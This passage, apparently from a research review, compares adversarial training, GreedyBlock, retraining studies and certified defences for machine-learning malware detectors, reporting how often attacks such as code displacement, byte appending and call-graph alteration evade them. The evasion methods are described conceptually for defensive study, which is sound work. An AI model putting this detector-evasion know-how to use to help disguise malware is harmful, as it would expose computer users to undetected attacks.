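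They also tested the combined network on attacks it had never trained on, adapted from *MAB-Malware* (2020), a program that learns which edits to a Windows file are most likely to evade a detector. Its edits include renaming or adding sections of the file and breaking its checksum, a number used to detect damage to the file. The combined network detected 49% of the altered files, compared with 23% for the original network.

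The training helped against unfamiliar edits, but half of the files still evaded detection. The results may overstate the attack's strength, because five of its seven types of edit sometimes produced files that no longer worked. The difference between the networks is more informative than either figure alone, though broken files could have affected the two networks differently.

### A second network

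Lucas and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on AvastNet, using five-round displacement and in-place rewriting, and found the same patterns. Each type of training protected best against its own attack, and displacement training protected against byte appending slightly better than in-place training did.

All three attacks succeeded more often against AvastNet than against MalConv. The team suggests this is because AvastNet reads at most 512 kilobytes of a file while MalConv reads two megabytes, so altered bytes make up a larger share of AvastNet's input. They did not test this explanation, and the two networks also differ in how they combine evidence across a file. The replication omitted training on byte appending because it would have taken too much computing time, so the severe loss of ordinary detection seen with larger appending budgets is known only for MalConv.

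### What the results leave open

The attacks work only on unpacked 32-bit Windows programs that the team's disassembler could process. About 27% of the files in the test set were packed, and adversarial training included no altered copies of packed files. The original network detected 93.0% of unaltered packed malware and 97.2% of unaltered unpacked malware. Lucas and colleagues do not report how well the retrained networks did on packed files. They note that a defender could extend the defence to more malware by unpacking files before scanning them, although unpacking does not always succeed.

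Testing on 100 files also limits precision. A measured success rate of 14% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 7% to 21%, so small differences between the retrained networks could be due to chance. The 100 files may also contain fewer than 100 independent cases, because files from the same family can be closely related and a quarter of the malware in the whole collection is labeled as one family, VirLock.

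The collection leaves out some hard cases. It contains only files of at most five megabytes that first appeared in 2020. The researchers labeled a file benign if no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged it and malicious if at least 40 did, and they excluded everything in between. The size limit probably matters least, since 95% of the files in Ember, the large commercial collection, are smaller. The label rule matters more because a detector's verdict would be most useful on disputed files.

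The test attacks may also have been too weak. The attacker knew everything about the network but used only the three methods the researchers had prepared, and a method designed to beat an adversarially trained network might do better. Later work gives some reason to expect this. *PhantomCall* (2026) tested an attack that alters the pattern of calls between functions, and it still succeeded against MalConv 81.0% of the time after light adversarial retraining, down from 99.9%. That retraining was much shorter than Lucas and colleagues' full pass, so part of the difference between the two studies' results may come from the amount of training.

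More varied training examples also seem to help. *REPLICANT* (2026) compares training against an attacker that optimises each file separately with training against one that learns a general strategy and produces more varied files. After training against the general-strategy attacker, both attackers succeeded about 10% to 16% of the time. After training against the per-file attacker, that attacker succeeded 36% of the time and the general-strategy attacker 62%. The combined network's advantage over the single-attack networks in 2023 is a simpler example of the same effect.

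### Computing time

The team cut the average time per file from 2,116 seconds to 132 for five-round in-place rewriting and from 233 seconds to 63 for displacement, mostly by fixing rare cases in which the software got stuck for days. A full pass of combined training then needed 220,000 altered copies at an average of 66 seconds each, or about 168 days on one processor. Spread over 140 parallel processes with no waiting, that would take a little more than a day. In practice, a full pass took between one and ten days on thirteen servers, depending on the attack.

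In-place rewriting took more processor time than displacement or byte appending, and gave the narrowest protection of the three. Lucas, Lin and colleagues estimate that making the altered files for the most robust network trained on it took 29.5 million seconds of processor time, or about 340 days, compared with 10.1 million seconds for displacement and 0.5 million for byte appending. These figures leave out the time spent updating the network.

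Testing also took a lot of computation, because each network had to be tested against thousands of attacks of up to 200 rounds. According to the follow-up, testing one detector, including the versions saved during training, took an average of about 17 days of processor time. A company that retrained its detector every month to keep up with new malware would have to repeat both training and testing each time. Lucas and colleagues also wanted to train on 200-round attacks, to see how much protection they lost by stopping early, but estimated that it could take months or years.

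Later work has tried to reduce the computation by making each training example with a single guided step. In *RoMA*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train a version of MalConv that identifies which hacking group wrote a piece of malware. They report over 80% accuracy under a strong white-box attack, more than twice that of the next-best method, and training more than twice as fast. This does not show that single-step training would protect a detector against displaced code, because the task was attribution and the changes were confined to parts of the file that hold no original instructions, such as the header and the padding at the end. Lucas and colleagues had earlier tried to save computation by dropping the requirement that the training copies run.

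## Training on guided changes that need not run

A detector never runs the files it learns from, so an altered copy of a malicious program can be useful for training even if it would crash. Its "malicious" label is strictly false, because a program that crashes does no harm, but training with that label teaches the network to ignore the altered bytes.

Most of the computing time in adversarial training goes to keeping the modified copies working. In 2024, Lucas and colleagues timed their three test attacks, allowing up to 200 rounds per attempt. On average, in-place rewriting took 908 seconds per file, displacement took 487 seconds and byte appending took about 5 seconds. To change code, the software must analyse the program's instructions, find safe alternatives and keep those that mislead the detector. Byte appending leaves the instructions unchanged, so it skips nearly all of this work.

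If the training copies need not run, a developer can change any byte to any value. Choosing the bytes takes only calculations on the network, much like those already done in training. The developer does not have to unpack or disassemble the file, so packed malware, which the 2023 adversarial training never altered, could in principle supply training copies too.

The saving weakens the link between training and the attacks that the defender fears. Adversarial training looks for the worst file in P(x), the set of versions of x that behave identically. Training on broken copies looks in a different set:

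Q(x) = all files that differ from x in at most a share b of their bytes

Most files in Q(x) do not work, and many working variants lie outside it because an attacker may add or alter more bytes than b allows. A network could therefore classify every file in Q(x) correctly and still fail on a file in P(x). Only experiments can show whether training on Q(x) also protects against files in P(x). For this reason, Lucas and colleagues called the method data augmentation in 2024, although they had called it adversarial training in 2023.

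### Greedy training

Displaced and appended copies both contain bytes chosen for their effect on the detector's verdict. Lucas and colleagues thought this was why training on them also protected against other attacks. In 2023, they reasoned that a network could learn to discount such bytes by training on any file that contained them, even if the file did not run.

They called this method Greedy training. It estimates how much each byte contributes to the verdict, then changes the most influential bytes, up to 1% of the file, to values that push the verdict towards the wrong answer. These altered copies made up half of every training batch, as the working copies did in adversarial training.

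After a full pass through the training data, displacement succeeded 67% of the time, down from 90%. The success rate of byte appending fell from 84% to 54%, and that of in-place rewriting from 26% to 22%. Training on randomly displaced copies left displacement's success rate at 78%, and training on guided displacement reduced it to 14%.

The method also reduced ordinary detection from 96% to 86% at the 0.1% false-alarm threshold. With budgets of 3% and 5%, detection fell much further and the attacks succeeded more often than against the original network. Lucas and colleagues suspected that training on broken files distorts the network more because those files differ more from real programs than working copies do. They advised against preferring Greedy training to the other methods.

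In 2024 they gave the Greedy network's ordinary detection rate as 76%. In the 2023 results, that was the rate after 10,000 batches, less than a fifth of a pass, and it rose to 86% after 55,000. The attack success rates listed in 2024 also match the 10,000-batch version. The team listed the most robust network from each type of training, so the earlier version presumably did slightly better against its strongest attack. This choice makes Greedy training look worse on ordinary files than it was after a full pass.

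### What GreedyBlock changes

Lucas and colleagues designed GreedyBlock in 2024 to fix both weaknesses of Greedy training, which gave only modest protection and made ordinary detection worse. Two of their changes to Greedy training are meant to improve protection.

Greedy training scatters the altered bytes through the file. GreedyBlock groups them into one to five unbroken blocks, because displacement and byte appending also produce unbroken stretches of chosen bytes. It places the blocks where they influence the verdict most. The team hoped that the network would learn to judge a file by larger portions of it instead of relying heavily on a few bytes, so that an attacker would have to change more bytes to alter the verdict.

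GreedyBlock also uses dropout, which sets a random part of a network's inputs or internal values to zero during training. Because no particular byte is sure to be present, the network has to base its classification on more of them.

The other changes protect accuracy on ordinary files. Only one file in each batch is an altered copy. If the batches still held eight files, the share of altered copies fell from a half to an eighth, which would lower the weight λ in the adversarial training goal from 0.5 to about 0.125. Making fewer copies also shortens each pass through the data. Lucas and colleagues tried budgets as low as 0.25% of the file, to keep the copies closer to real programs, and trained for up to three passes instead of one. The extra passes give the network more time to recover its accuracy on ordinary files, which was still improving when the 2023 training runs ended.

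Because the team did not know the best settings in advance, they trained MalConv with every combination of five budgets and five levels of dropout in each of two places, 125 networks in all. They tested each network after one, two and three training passes, which gave 375 models. As expected, networks trained without altered copies had little protection. Heavy dropout on the input bytes also tended to reduce protection.

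These comparisons leave the contribution of the blocks unclear. No network in the set combined scattered bytes with all the other improvements, and none had blocks in half of every batch. Most of the gain over Greedy training may come from the blocks or from the gentler training. The method is also sensitive to its settings, since 129 of the 375 models detected less than 80% of ordinary malware.

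### The best of 375 models

Lucas and colleagues define robustness as one minus the success rate of the strongest of seven attacks. The original MalConv scored 0.01, the network adversarially trained on all three kinds of attack scored 0.67, and the best GreedyBlock model scored 0.83. The table compares them attack by attack, with the Greedy figures from 2024.

| Measure | Original | Greedy | Adversarial, all three attacks | Best GreedyBlock |
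|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-place rewriting succeeds | 26% | 30% | 13% | 10% |
| Displacement, 1% budget | 78% | 55% | 10% | 5% |
| Displacement, 3% budget | 94% | 69% | 12% | 10% |
| Displacement, 5% budget | 99% | 79% | 21% | 16% |
| Byte appending, 1% budget | 65% | 49% | 9% | 8% |
| Byte appending, 3% budget | 90% | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| Byte appending, 5% budget | 95% | 70% | 33% | 17% |
| Ordinary detection | 96% | 76% | 91% | 96% |
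| Training time, seconds | – | 200,000 | 14,960,000 | 929,000 |

GreedyBlock did better than combined adversarial training against every attack. The largest gap was 16 points, for byte appending at the 5% budget, and the gaps for the other six attacks were between one and six points. Averaged over all seven, attacks succeeded 12% of the time against GreedyBlock and 17% against the adversarially trained network. Networks trained on a single kind of code change did as well as GreedyBlock or better against that change. In-place rewriting succeeded 7% of the time against the network trained only on it, and displacement succeeded 5%, 8% and 11% of the time at the three budgets against the network trained only on displacement. The network trained only on byte appending did worse than GreedyBlock even against byte appending, which succeeded 19%, 37% and 50% of the time.

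The stronger argument for GreedyBlock is that it preserved ordinary detection. The difference between 91% and 96% is about 700 of the 13,906 malicious test files. If an attacker displaced code in every malicious file, GreedyBlock would catch about 86% of the malware and the combined adversarial network about 78%.

Lucas and colleagues also checked whether training on whole blocks had made the network vulnerable to tiny edits. They made 214 attempts against each network, each time changing between one and five of the most influential bytes in a file. One attempt evaded the original network and none evaded the GreedyBlock model. The test showed no new weakness, but the original network already resisted tiny edits so well that the test could not have shown an improvement.

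### How far to trust the 17%

The team attacked all 375 models with the same 100 malicious files, picked the most robust model and reported its results on those files. They don't report testing it on other files. Picking the best of many noisy measurements makes the chosen model look better than it is. If attacks really had a worst-case success rate of 20% against twenty of the models, the rates measured on 100 random files each would typically vary by about four points, and the lowest of the twenty would average 12% or 13%.

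The actual bias is probably smaller than in that example. All the models were tested on the same files, so an unusually easy set would have improved all their results by similar amounts and changed their order only a little. A second bias works in the opposite direction, because robustness depends on the highest of seven measured rates, and the highest of several noisy rates tends to be too high.

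Even without selection, the 17 successes in 100 files against the GreedyBlock model give a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 26% for the true rate. The interval for the 33% success rate against the adversarially trained network is about 25% to 43%. The gap is unlikely to be pure chance, since it is more than two and a half times its standard error even if the two results are treated as coming from separate sets of files. But selection favoured GreedyBlock, because its model was the best of 375 and the adversarially trained network was the best of only three saved versions.

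The team could have run a cleaner test by choosing the model on some of the 8,548 malicious validation files that the attack software could alter, then attacking it once with the 100 test files. The ordinary detection rate of 96% is much more reliable, because it comes from 13,906 files and the team did not choose the model based on it.

By the reported times, GreedyBlock took 929,000 seconds (about 11 days) and adversarial training took 15 million (about 173 days), a 16-fold saving. Lucas and colleagues call this conservative because the adversarial figure leaves out the time spent updating the network. However, they calculated that figure by adding up the times of many parallel attacks, and measured GreedyBlock by elapsed time on one server. A single training process can use several processor cores at once, so the saving in computation may be smaller than 16-fold.

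Finding the best settings also took a long time. Training times ranged from under 100,000 seconds to over a million. Even at 100,000 seconds each, the 125 networks would have taken 12.5 million seconds, nearly as long as one combined adversarial training run. A developer could skip the search by reusing the best settings, provided that those settings also suit newer files.

### Predicting robustness without the expensive attacks

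Attacking all 375 models took several months. Lucas and colleagues therefore looked for robustness proxies, which are cheap measurements that predict how a model will fare against the full attacks. They used three kinds:

- how strongly and how smoothly the verdict depends on individual bytes, because robust image classifiers tend to respond more smoothly to their inputs;
- the success rate of byte appending, which takes seconds per file;
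- the model's ordinary detection rate and score threshold at 0.1% false alarms.

The team attacked some models in full and fitted a linear formula to predict robustness from the proxies. They then ranked the remaining models by predicted robustness and attacked only the top tenth. In one trial, a formula fitted to 81 models produced predictions for the other 294 that had a correlation of 0.92 with measured robustness. This approach almost always found the best model after full attacks on 110 models instead of 375. Leaving out models with poor ordinary detection reduced the number to 69. In a third trial, the team also stopped training the less promising networks early, which reduced the full attacks to 50 and the training passes from 375 to 219.

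Part of the correlation is expected because robustness depends on the strongest attack, and byte appending, which is measured directly, is one of the candidates. For the best GreedyBlock model, byte appending was the strongest attack. The proxies also predicted the success of displacement alone, though less closely, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.79 in the first two trials.

The proxies were better at eliminating weak models than at ranking good ones. Among the 12 networks left at the end of the third trial, predicted and measured robustness were almost uncorrelated (0.06), so a developer would still have to attack those networks to compare them. The formula was also fitted only to particular attacks, so it may not predict robustness to a new one.

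### Evidence from other networks and other groups

Lucas and colleagues repeated the GreedyBlock experiment on AvastNet with a smaller set of 101 models. Their results table shows that the strongest attack succeeded 12% of the time against the best model, a robustness of 0.88. Their text gives 0.71 for the same experiment and does not explain the difference. Ordinary detection was 96%. Both robustness figures are far above the 0.01 of the best adversarially trained AvastNet, but that is a weak baseline. The adversarially trained versions had been trained only on code changes, and byte appending defeated almost all of their detections.

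The time saved on AvastNet was also smaller. GreedyBlock took 3.2 million seconds, compared with 6.1 million for displacement training and 13.9 million for in-place rewriting.

Both networks learned from the same collection of 2020 files. Lucas and colleagues expect the method to work on other data, partly because their earlier attacks gave similar results on a different collection. But those results concern the attacks, and are weak evidence of whether the protection would transfer.

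No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) ranked 30 Windows malware detectors trained on the same files. They cited both the 2023 and the 2024 work but left out adversarial training. They judged it too slow for their training set, which was more than twice as large, and noted that missing attack code made exact reproduction impractical.

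The objection about code applies mainly to adversarial training. GreedyBlock uses none of the attacks during training, so a developer would need them only to test the finished detector. The objection about time is harder to assess, because it is unknown how long GreedyBlock would take on a fast graphics card. Lucas and colleagues trained on ordinary processors, whereas Ponte and colleagues used such a card to train an undefended MalConv in under 20 hours.

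In 2026, Rullo tested synthetic training examples that are points in MalConv's internal representation rather than files. Rullo made them by moving benign examples towards a malware family, which took about six minutes per family, while each of 11 file-altering attacks took between 7.5 and 153 minutes. Fifty synthetic examples worked about as well as 500, which suggests that variety matters more than number.

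Rullo's gain in detecting new variants came with a rise in false alarms from under 1% to between 1% and 8%. Greedy training led to more missed malware instead, because Lucas and colleagues reset the threshold to keep false alarms at 0.1%. Rullo's experiment supports the principle that training examples need not run, but it does not replicate GreedyBlock, because Rullo retrained only the network's last layer and aimed to recognise families known from just five samples.

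Results for detectors that adapt to changing malware are less encouraging. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that adversarial training on the detectors' original data helped against changes to their numerical features, but against changes to the program files, it brought only marginal gains and severely reduced ordinary detection. The researchers conclude that adversarial training designed around attacks on image classifiers does not carry over to malware. GreedyBlock may have avoided this problem because its altered blocks imitate what displacement and byte appending do to a file, but it may not protect as well against an attack that leaves a different pattern.

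## Retests against new attacks and newer malware

A detector that resists an attack in one experiment can still fail later. An attacker may run a stronger version of the same attack, for example by searching longer or changing more of the file, or may make a kind of change that the training examples did not contain. Malware may also change over time as new programs and families appear, even if nobody is trying to fool a detector. Lucas and colleagues tested their adversarially trained networks and GreedyBlock mainly against three attacks, on files from 2020. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover more of these cases, though several use much less training.

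### Brief retraining against one attack

*PhantomCall* (September 2026) presents an attack that changes the pattern of calls between a program's functions by adding working but useless ones. The researchers tested it with malware from 2025 against MalConv, the graph network MalGraph, and SAFE+GNN, a small graph network they trained themselves. The best version succeeded 85% to 100% of the time, depending on the detector and the false-alarm limit.

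A defence was tested by training each detector for one or two more passes over 300 altered malicious files and 300 benign ones. The thresholds were then reset to a 1% false-alarm rate, and the attack was run again, guided by the retrained detector.

| Detector | Attack success before | Attack success after | Files tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 99.9% | 81.0% | 1,123 |
| MalGraph | 97.1% | 82.7% | 1,936 |
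| SAFE+GNN | 85.0% | 26.3% | 1,000 |

Attacks that still succeeded against MalConv and MalGraph after retraining also took more effort. They had to change two to three times as many places in each file, and they produced evading files 2.7 to 4.4 times more slowly. Successful attacks on SAFE+GNN took no more effort than before.

Much of the spread between 26% and 83% probably comes from how aggressively the researchers could retrain each network. They trained SAFE+GNN on a 2024 collection and drew its new examples from the same collection, so they could use a learning rate (the size of each correction) ten times MalConv's and five times MalGraph's. They got MalConv and MalGraph already trained from the MalGuise team and could not obtain the original training data. When they retrained these two more aggressively, the error on the training files grew, which they attribute to a mismatch between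 the old data and the new.

The size of the change may matter too, since a network can probably learn to recognise a large addition more easily than a tiny one. To fool SAFE+GNN at the 1% limit, the attack enlarged files by a median of 16.5%, compared with less than 0.5% for the other two detectors. The researchers did not test these explanations separately.

The retest included only files that a detector caught both before and after retraining. This keeps the comparison fair but leaves out any files that retraining made it miss. MalConv caught 3,662 of the malicious files at its original threshold, but only 1,123 remained in this test. Some of that drop comes from the reset thresholds, and the results do not show how much comes from retraining.

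Lucas and colleagues trained on more than 700 times as many altered copies, so the 81% and 83% figures are weak evidence about full adversarial training. Those figures do show that a developer cannot rely on a quick repair with a few hundred examples.

### Rules that recognise one attack

*PhantomCall* also tested whether simple rules could catch the altered files from traces the attack leaves behind. It measured false alarms on 6,867 benign programs and tested the rules on the original attack and on a modified version whose added functions have a more complex structure.

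| Rule | Original attack caught | Modified attack caught | Benign files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file has runnable code outside the usual section | 100% | 100% | 9.5% |
| The same, and the extra functions have the simple structure typical of the attack | 99.9% | 10.5% | 0.1% |
| The file is unusually large | 25.0% | 24.1% | 11.3% |
| Any of the three rules applies | 100% | 100% | 17.4% |
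| All three rules apply | 25.0% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

The rules that catch every altered file cause false alarms because many legitimate programs share the same traits. About 650 of the benign programs kept runnable code in an extra section. False-alarm rates of 9.5% and 17.4% are 95 and 174 times the usual 0.1% limit. File size is a poor clue because malware varies so much in size even before it is altered. A size limit high enough to pass most benign files also passes most altered ones.

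The narrow rule based on function structure looked nearly perfect until the researchers modified the attack to avoid it. But the modification also made the attack less successful against the detectors themselves. Its success rate fell from 85.0% to 50.7% against SAFE+GNN at the 1% limit, by about five points against MalGraph, and by less than three against MalConv. A rule that attackers can avoid can therefore still be useful if avoiding it weakens the attack against the detector.

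### Repeating the attack and the retraining

After a detector is retrained on the files that fooled it, an attacker who searches again may find different files that evade it. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) therefore alternated attacks with retraining. In each round, the attacker altered the malicious training files until they fooled the current detector, and the defender retrained the detector on the original data plus the altered files from all earlier rounds. The researchers stopped when the attacker could find almost no new evading files.

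The detector was a random forest that classifies files using a standard list of numerical properties. The attack was MAB-Malware, whose edits Lucas and colleagues had adapted for one of their tests. The team trained and tested a separate detector for each of three malware families, using 250 malicious and 250 benign files per family.

| Family | Evasion with no defence | After one round of retraining | After alternating training | Altered files used in alternating training |
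|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% | 278 |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% | 371 |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% | 465 |

One round of retraining was nearly enough for the Mokes detector but did almost nothing for the DCRat detector. The attacker found 155 files that evaded the DCRat detector in each of three successive rounds, then found none. A developer who stopped after two rounds would have seen no progress. This may be one reason for the *PhantomCall* results, because *PhantomCall* retrained only once. Nobody has reported whether more rounds would have lowered its 81% and 83%.

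Alternating training is a coarser form of adversarial training. Lucas and colleagues updated their network after every small batch. Jurečková and colleagues used a random forest, which has to be rebuilt for each update, so they trained it in a few large rounds.

Their near-perfect results come from test sets that, judging by the percentages, held only 48, 53 and 50 malicious files. With no evasions in 48 files, the true evasion rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. The team chose the three families because MAB-Malware had already worked well on them, and each detector only had to separate one family from benign files. By comparison, *PhantomCall* used malware from 217 families.

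The altered training files were also all malicious, so the forest could have learned that the kinds of edit MAB-Malware makes are a sign of malware. The tests would not have revealed this because the benign files were unedited.

Most importantly, the same tool produced the training and test files, so the test shows that a defender can exhaust one attacker's options, at least on a small collection, but not what happens when the attacker switches tools. The nearest evidence on that is the 2023 experiment, where unfamiliar edits still got about half of the files past the network trained on three attacks.

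### Stronger attacks of a familiar kind

A defence can also look strong because the tests were weak. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) retested eight Android detectors with a new attack. These detectors take 10,000 yes-or-no features as input, such as whether an app requests a certain permission, rather than opcode sequences. Earlier tests had mostly used attacks from image classification, where inputs change gradually, and rounding the results to yes or no made many of the attacks fail. The new attack was designed for yes-or-no features and looks for the fewest changes needed to evade detection.

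The table covers an undefended network and the three adversarially trained ones. The last network in the table also has a second detector that checks for altered inputs, and it classifies anything suspicious as malware.

| Training | Success with at most 10 changed features | With at most 50 | With no limit | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 3.13% |
| One type of attack | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 6.45% |
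| A mixture of attacks | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 9.61% |
| A mixture of attacks, plus a second detector | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 10.43% |

In its original evaluation, the network in the last row kept the success rates of 15 attacks below 16.55%, even when the attacks could make any number of changes. The new attack reached 94.56% when it took the second detector into account, but only 3.32% of the altered apps got through when it ignored that detector.

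Adversarial training still made evasion harder. An attacker allowed ten changes succeeded about a quarter as often against the network trained on a mixture of attacks as against the undefended one. Some of that gain may come from flagging apps more readily, since the trained network flagged three times as many benign apps, and Jafari and Shameli-Sendi did not set the networks to the same false-alarm rate. The attacks were also tested at the feature level, on apps from 2011 to 2018, so the results probably overstate how many working apps would evade the detectors.

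An April 2026 study, *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, found a similar weakness in a newer type of detector. The detector converts each Windows file to an image and classifies it with a network first trained to recognise photographs. To adapt to new malware, it trains each month on a fixed set of labelled files from March to May 2024 and 500 labelled files from the latest month. It is trained to represent both groups in the same way, so that what it learned from the old files carries over to the new ones. The researchers tested it on malware from the following month and repeated this for five months.

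One of their two attacks uses full knowledge of the network to shift the brightness of every pixel in the image by up to a fixed amount. They trained some versions of the detector on shifts of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 and others on shifts of up to 8. The best version trained on the smaller shifts let through 3.2% of files altered by the same amount, but 75.9% when the attacker used the larger shifts. Training on the larger shifts reduced that figure to 12.1%, but ordinary detection fell from 70.3% to 57.5%.

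Displacement behaved differently in the 2023 experiment, where training on a small budget also protected against larger ones. This may be because a larger displacement budget adds more blocks of a kind the network has already learned to discount, while a larger pixel shift changes every input value by more than in training.

### Protection against a different kind of change

The second attack in the April 2026 study was MalGuise, which alters working files and needs only the detector's score. The researchers trained some versions of the detector on pixel shifts and others on MalGuise files, then attacked every version both ways to measure whether protection carries over from one attack to the other. All figures in the table except training time are averages over the five months and over false-alarm limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The two versions that learned from pixel shifts were trained on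 altered copies of both old and recent files.

| Training copies | Larger pixel shifts succeed | MalGuise succeeds | Ordinary detection | Hours of training per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Small pixel shifts | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Larger pixel shifts | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise on recent malware | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise on old and recent malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

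Training against one attack did not protect the detector against the other. Training on MalGuise files left it fully vulnerable to pixel shifts. Training on pixel shifts changed MalGuise's success by less than three points, which cannot be distinguished from chance because the monthly results varied by around seven points or more.

The researchers explain this by how the changes are spread. Pixel shifts alter the whole image slightly, whereas MalGuise alters only a few places in the file. Displacement training did help against byte appending in 2023, but both attacks insert chosen bytes, so protection seems to extend to changes that leave similar traces.

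For someone defending real computers, the more serious failure is that training on pixel shifts, the standard form of adversarial training for images, gave no measurable protection against changes an attacker can make to a working file. The other failure matters less because shifting every pixel would change every byte of a program, so the result would almost never run and an attacker could not use it directly.

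MalGuise did surprisingly badly against the undefended detector. The researchers found that it still evaded a MalConv model over 90% of the time on the same collection of malware, so a faulty copy of the attack was not the cause. They think the reason is that a network trained on photographs responds to broad patterns and is barely affected by small local changes. If that is right, the choice of detector did more to stop MalGuise than the adversarial training did.

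The MalGuise figures also come from few files. To compare all nine versions fairly, the researchers attacked only the malware that every version caught. The version trained on both old and recent MalGuise files caught so little that only 54 to 541 files remained, depending on the month and the false-alarm limit. These were the easiest files to recognise, so the attack would probably succeed more often on the excluded malware.

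If an attacker used MalGuise on all malware, the share each version caught would be roughly its ordinary detection rate multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. The undefended detector would catch about 61% of the malware. Training on recent MalGuise files would raise this to about 66%, but adding the old files would cut it to about 30%. That last version is by far the worst detector, even though it has the lowest attack success rate in the table. The researchers suggest that altered copies of old malware confuse the network because they resemble neither the ordinary old files nor the new ones. Making these copies took 17.7 of the 18.4 hours.

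The researchers propose, but have not built, a system that runs several specialised detectors side by side and raises an alarm if any one of them does. An attacker would have to fool all the detectors at once, but their false alarms would add up. Two detectors that each flag 1% of benign files could together flag up to 2%.

Li, Ming and colleagues (2025) addressed a related task in *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection*. They built Pack-ALM, a model that detects packed files. Many existing tools detect packing by looking for bytes that appear random, but malware authors have learned to encode packed data so that it looks less random. Li and colleagues cite research that found this in more than 30% of malware samples.

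Pack-ALM instead decodes the whole file as if it were instructions. Packed data turns into nonsense instructions, which the model learns to tell from real ones. In tests on over 37,000 files, including files from packers absent from training and from packers customised to avoid detection, it outperformed the randomness-based tools and other language models for machine code.

Pack-ALM has an advantage over malware detectors because every packed file must contain packed data, however its author disguises it, while malware has no comparable ingredient common to all of it. Pack-ALM also does not classify files as malicious or benign, and legitimate developers pack their programs too. Its results are therefore encouraging mainly for choosing which files to unpack before scanning.

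### Malware that changes by itself

Drift reduces detection even when nobody attacks the detector. In the collection used for *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, each month of 2024 included malware from between 81 and 126 families, and 27% to 50% of those families had not appeared the month before. The undefended detector adapted every month but still missed about 30% of the next month's malware. By the rough calculation above, MalGuise would lower its detection rate by only another nine percentage points. The researchers had to label 500 new files a month even to keep the miss rate without attacks near 30%, because with fewer labels the threshold needed for a low false-alarm rate rose so high that the detector flagged almost nothing.

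The benign files in that study had no dates, so the researchers treated legitimate software as unchanging. Legitimate software also changes, which may raise a detector's false-alarm rate over time. The study's figures do not include this effect.

Drift can also distort the measurement of an attack. If the test malware is unlike the training malware, a detector may already be unsure about it, and an attack then needs to do little. *PhantomCall* checked for this by comparing the 2024 training files for SAFE+GNN with the 2025 test files. About 73% of the test families also appeared in training, and these covered 95% to 97% of the test files with a known family. On malware that the detectors had scored at 0.95 or higher, the attack still succeeded at least 84.5% of the time, so drift is unlikely to explain much of its success.

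In October 2026, Rullo presented Phantomware, a method for campaigns so new that analysts have only a few samples. Rullo imitated such campaigns with malware from 2019 and 2020. For each of 57 families, Rullo trained MalConv on the other families and five files from the chosen one, then tested it on that family's ten most recent files. MalConv caught all ten files in 34 families and missed 60 of the 570 files overall.

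Retraining the network with Phantomware's synthetic examples improved detection in 20 of the 23 difficult families. Within those 23 families, detection rose from 170 to 218 of 230 files, or from 74% to 95%. Overall detection rose from 89% to 98%, but those figures include the 34 families that did not need augmentation. False alarms also rose, so part of the gain comes from the detector flagging files more readily. It is unknown how much of the gain would remain at a fixed false-alarm rate.

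Rullo argues that adversarial training protects only against the patterns of change in its training examples, and that nobody can predict which patterns future malware will show. Some new versions will change the malware's behaviour as well as its code. For example, a ransomware family may start running inside another program's process, and no set of behaviour-preserving changes would produce that version.

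Protection did not carry over between pixel shifts and MalGuise, which supports the first part of this argument. Rullo's own comparison gives weaker support to the argument as a whole. Retraining MalConv on files altered by 11 different attacks, made from the same five samples per family, performed about as well as Phantomware in 18 of the 23 families and worse in five. Examples made to fool a detector thus helped it recognise real new versions that nobody had made to fool it. They also raised the false alarm rate, to more than 10% in three cases.

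Retraining on files from a single attack gave erratic results. In the Vflooder family, the original network caught one of the ten test files. After retraining on five altered files from one attack, it caught all ten, but after retraining on 49 files from another, it caught only four. Those 49 files lay close together in the network's internal representation and so added little new information. The choice of attack mattered more than the number of examples, and the best choice differed between families, so a developer would not know in advance which attack to use. Phantomware avoids this uncertainty because it does not depend on any attack succeeding.

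Rullo also tested the retrained networks on malware altered to fool the original MalConv, and they caught 1,886 of 1,961 files, or 96%. This test is easier than the others in this section because the attacker had aimed at the old detector. Any shift in the decision boundary would have caught some of the files, and the retrained networks were already flagging more files of every kind. An attacker who could query the retrained network would probably do better, as one did against the Android detector that stopped nearly every attack until the attacker took its second detector into account.

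## Mathematical guarantees against small edits

Every attack success rate so far comes from specific attacks, and a stronger attack could succeed more often. Defences for image classifiers have a poor record against stronger attacks. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) cites a case in which, months before a major 2018 machine-learning conference, researchers broke six of the nine defences accepted for it.

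The proof behind a certified defence covers every change within its stated limit, including those no attacker has thought of yet. The proof does not show that the verdict is right. If the detector misses a malicious file, it will also miss every altered version within the limit. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test files that the detector classifies correctly and whose verdicts provably stay the same under any change up to a given limit.

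### Edit distance

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-element deletions, insertions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Changing "load, add, compare, jump" into "load, add, move, compare, call" takes two edits, inserting "move" and replacing "jump" with "call". Comparing the sequences position by position would exaggerate many changes, because one byte inserted near the start of a file shifts every byte after it.

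A certified radius of r means the detector gives the same verdict on every sequence within edit distance r of the original. Checking these sequences one by one is impossible, since a radius of 128 bytes would require more than 10³⁰⁸ runs of the detector. Nobody can list exactly which edited files still work, so Huang and colleagues' guarantee covers broken files as well as working ones. This makes it stronger than necessary within the radius, but many working variants of a program lie far outside it.

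### Random deletion and a vote

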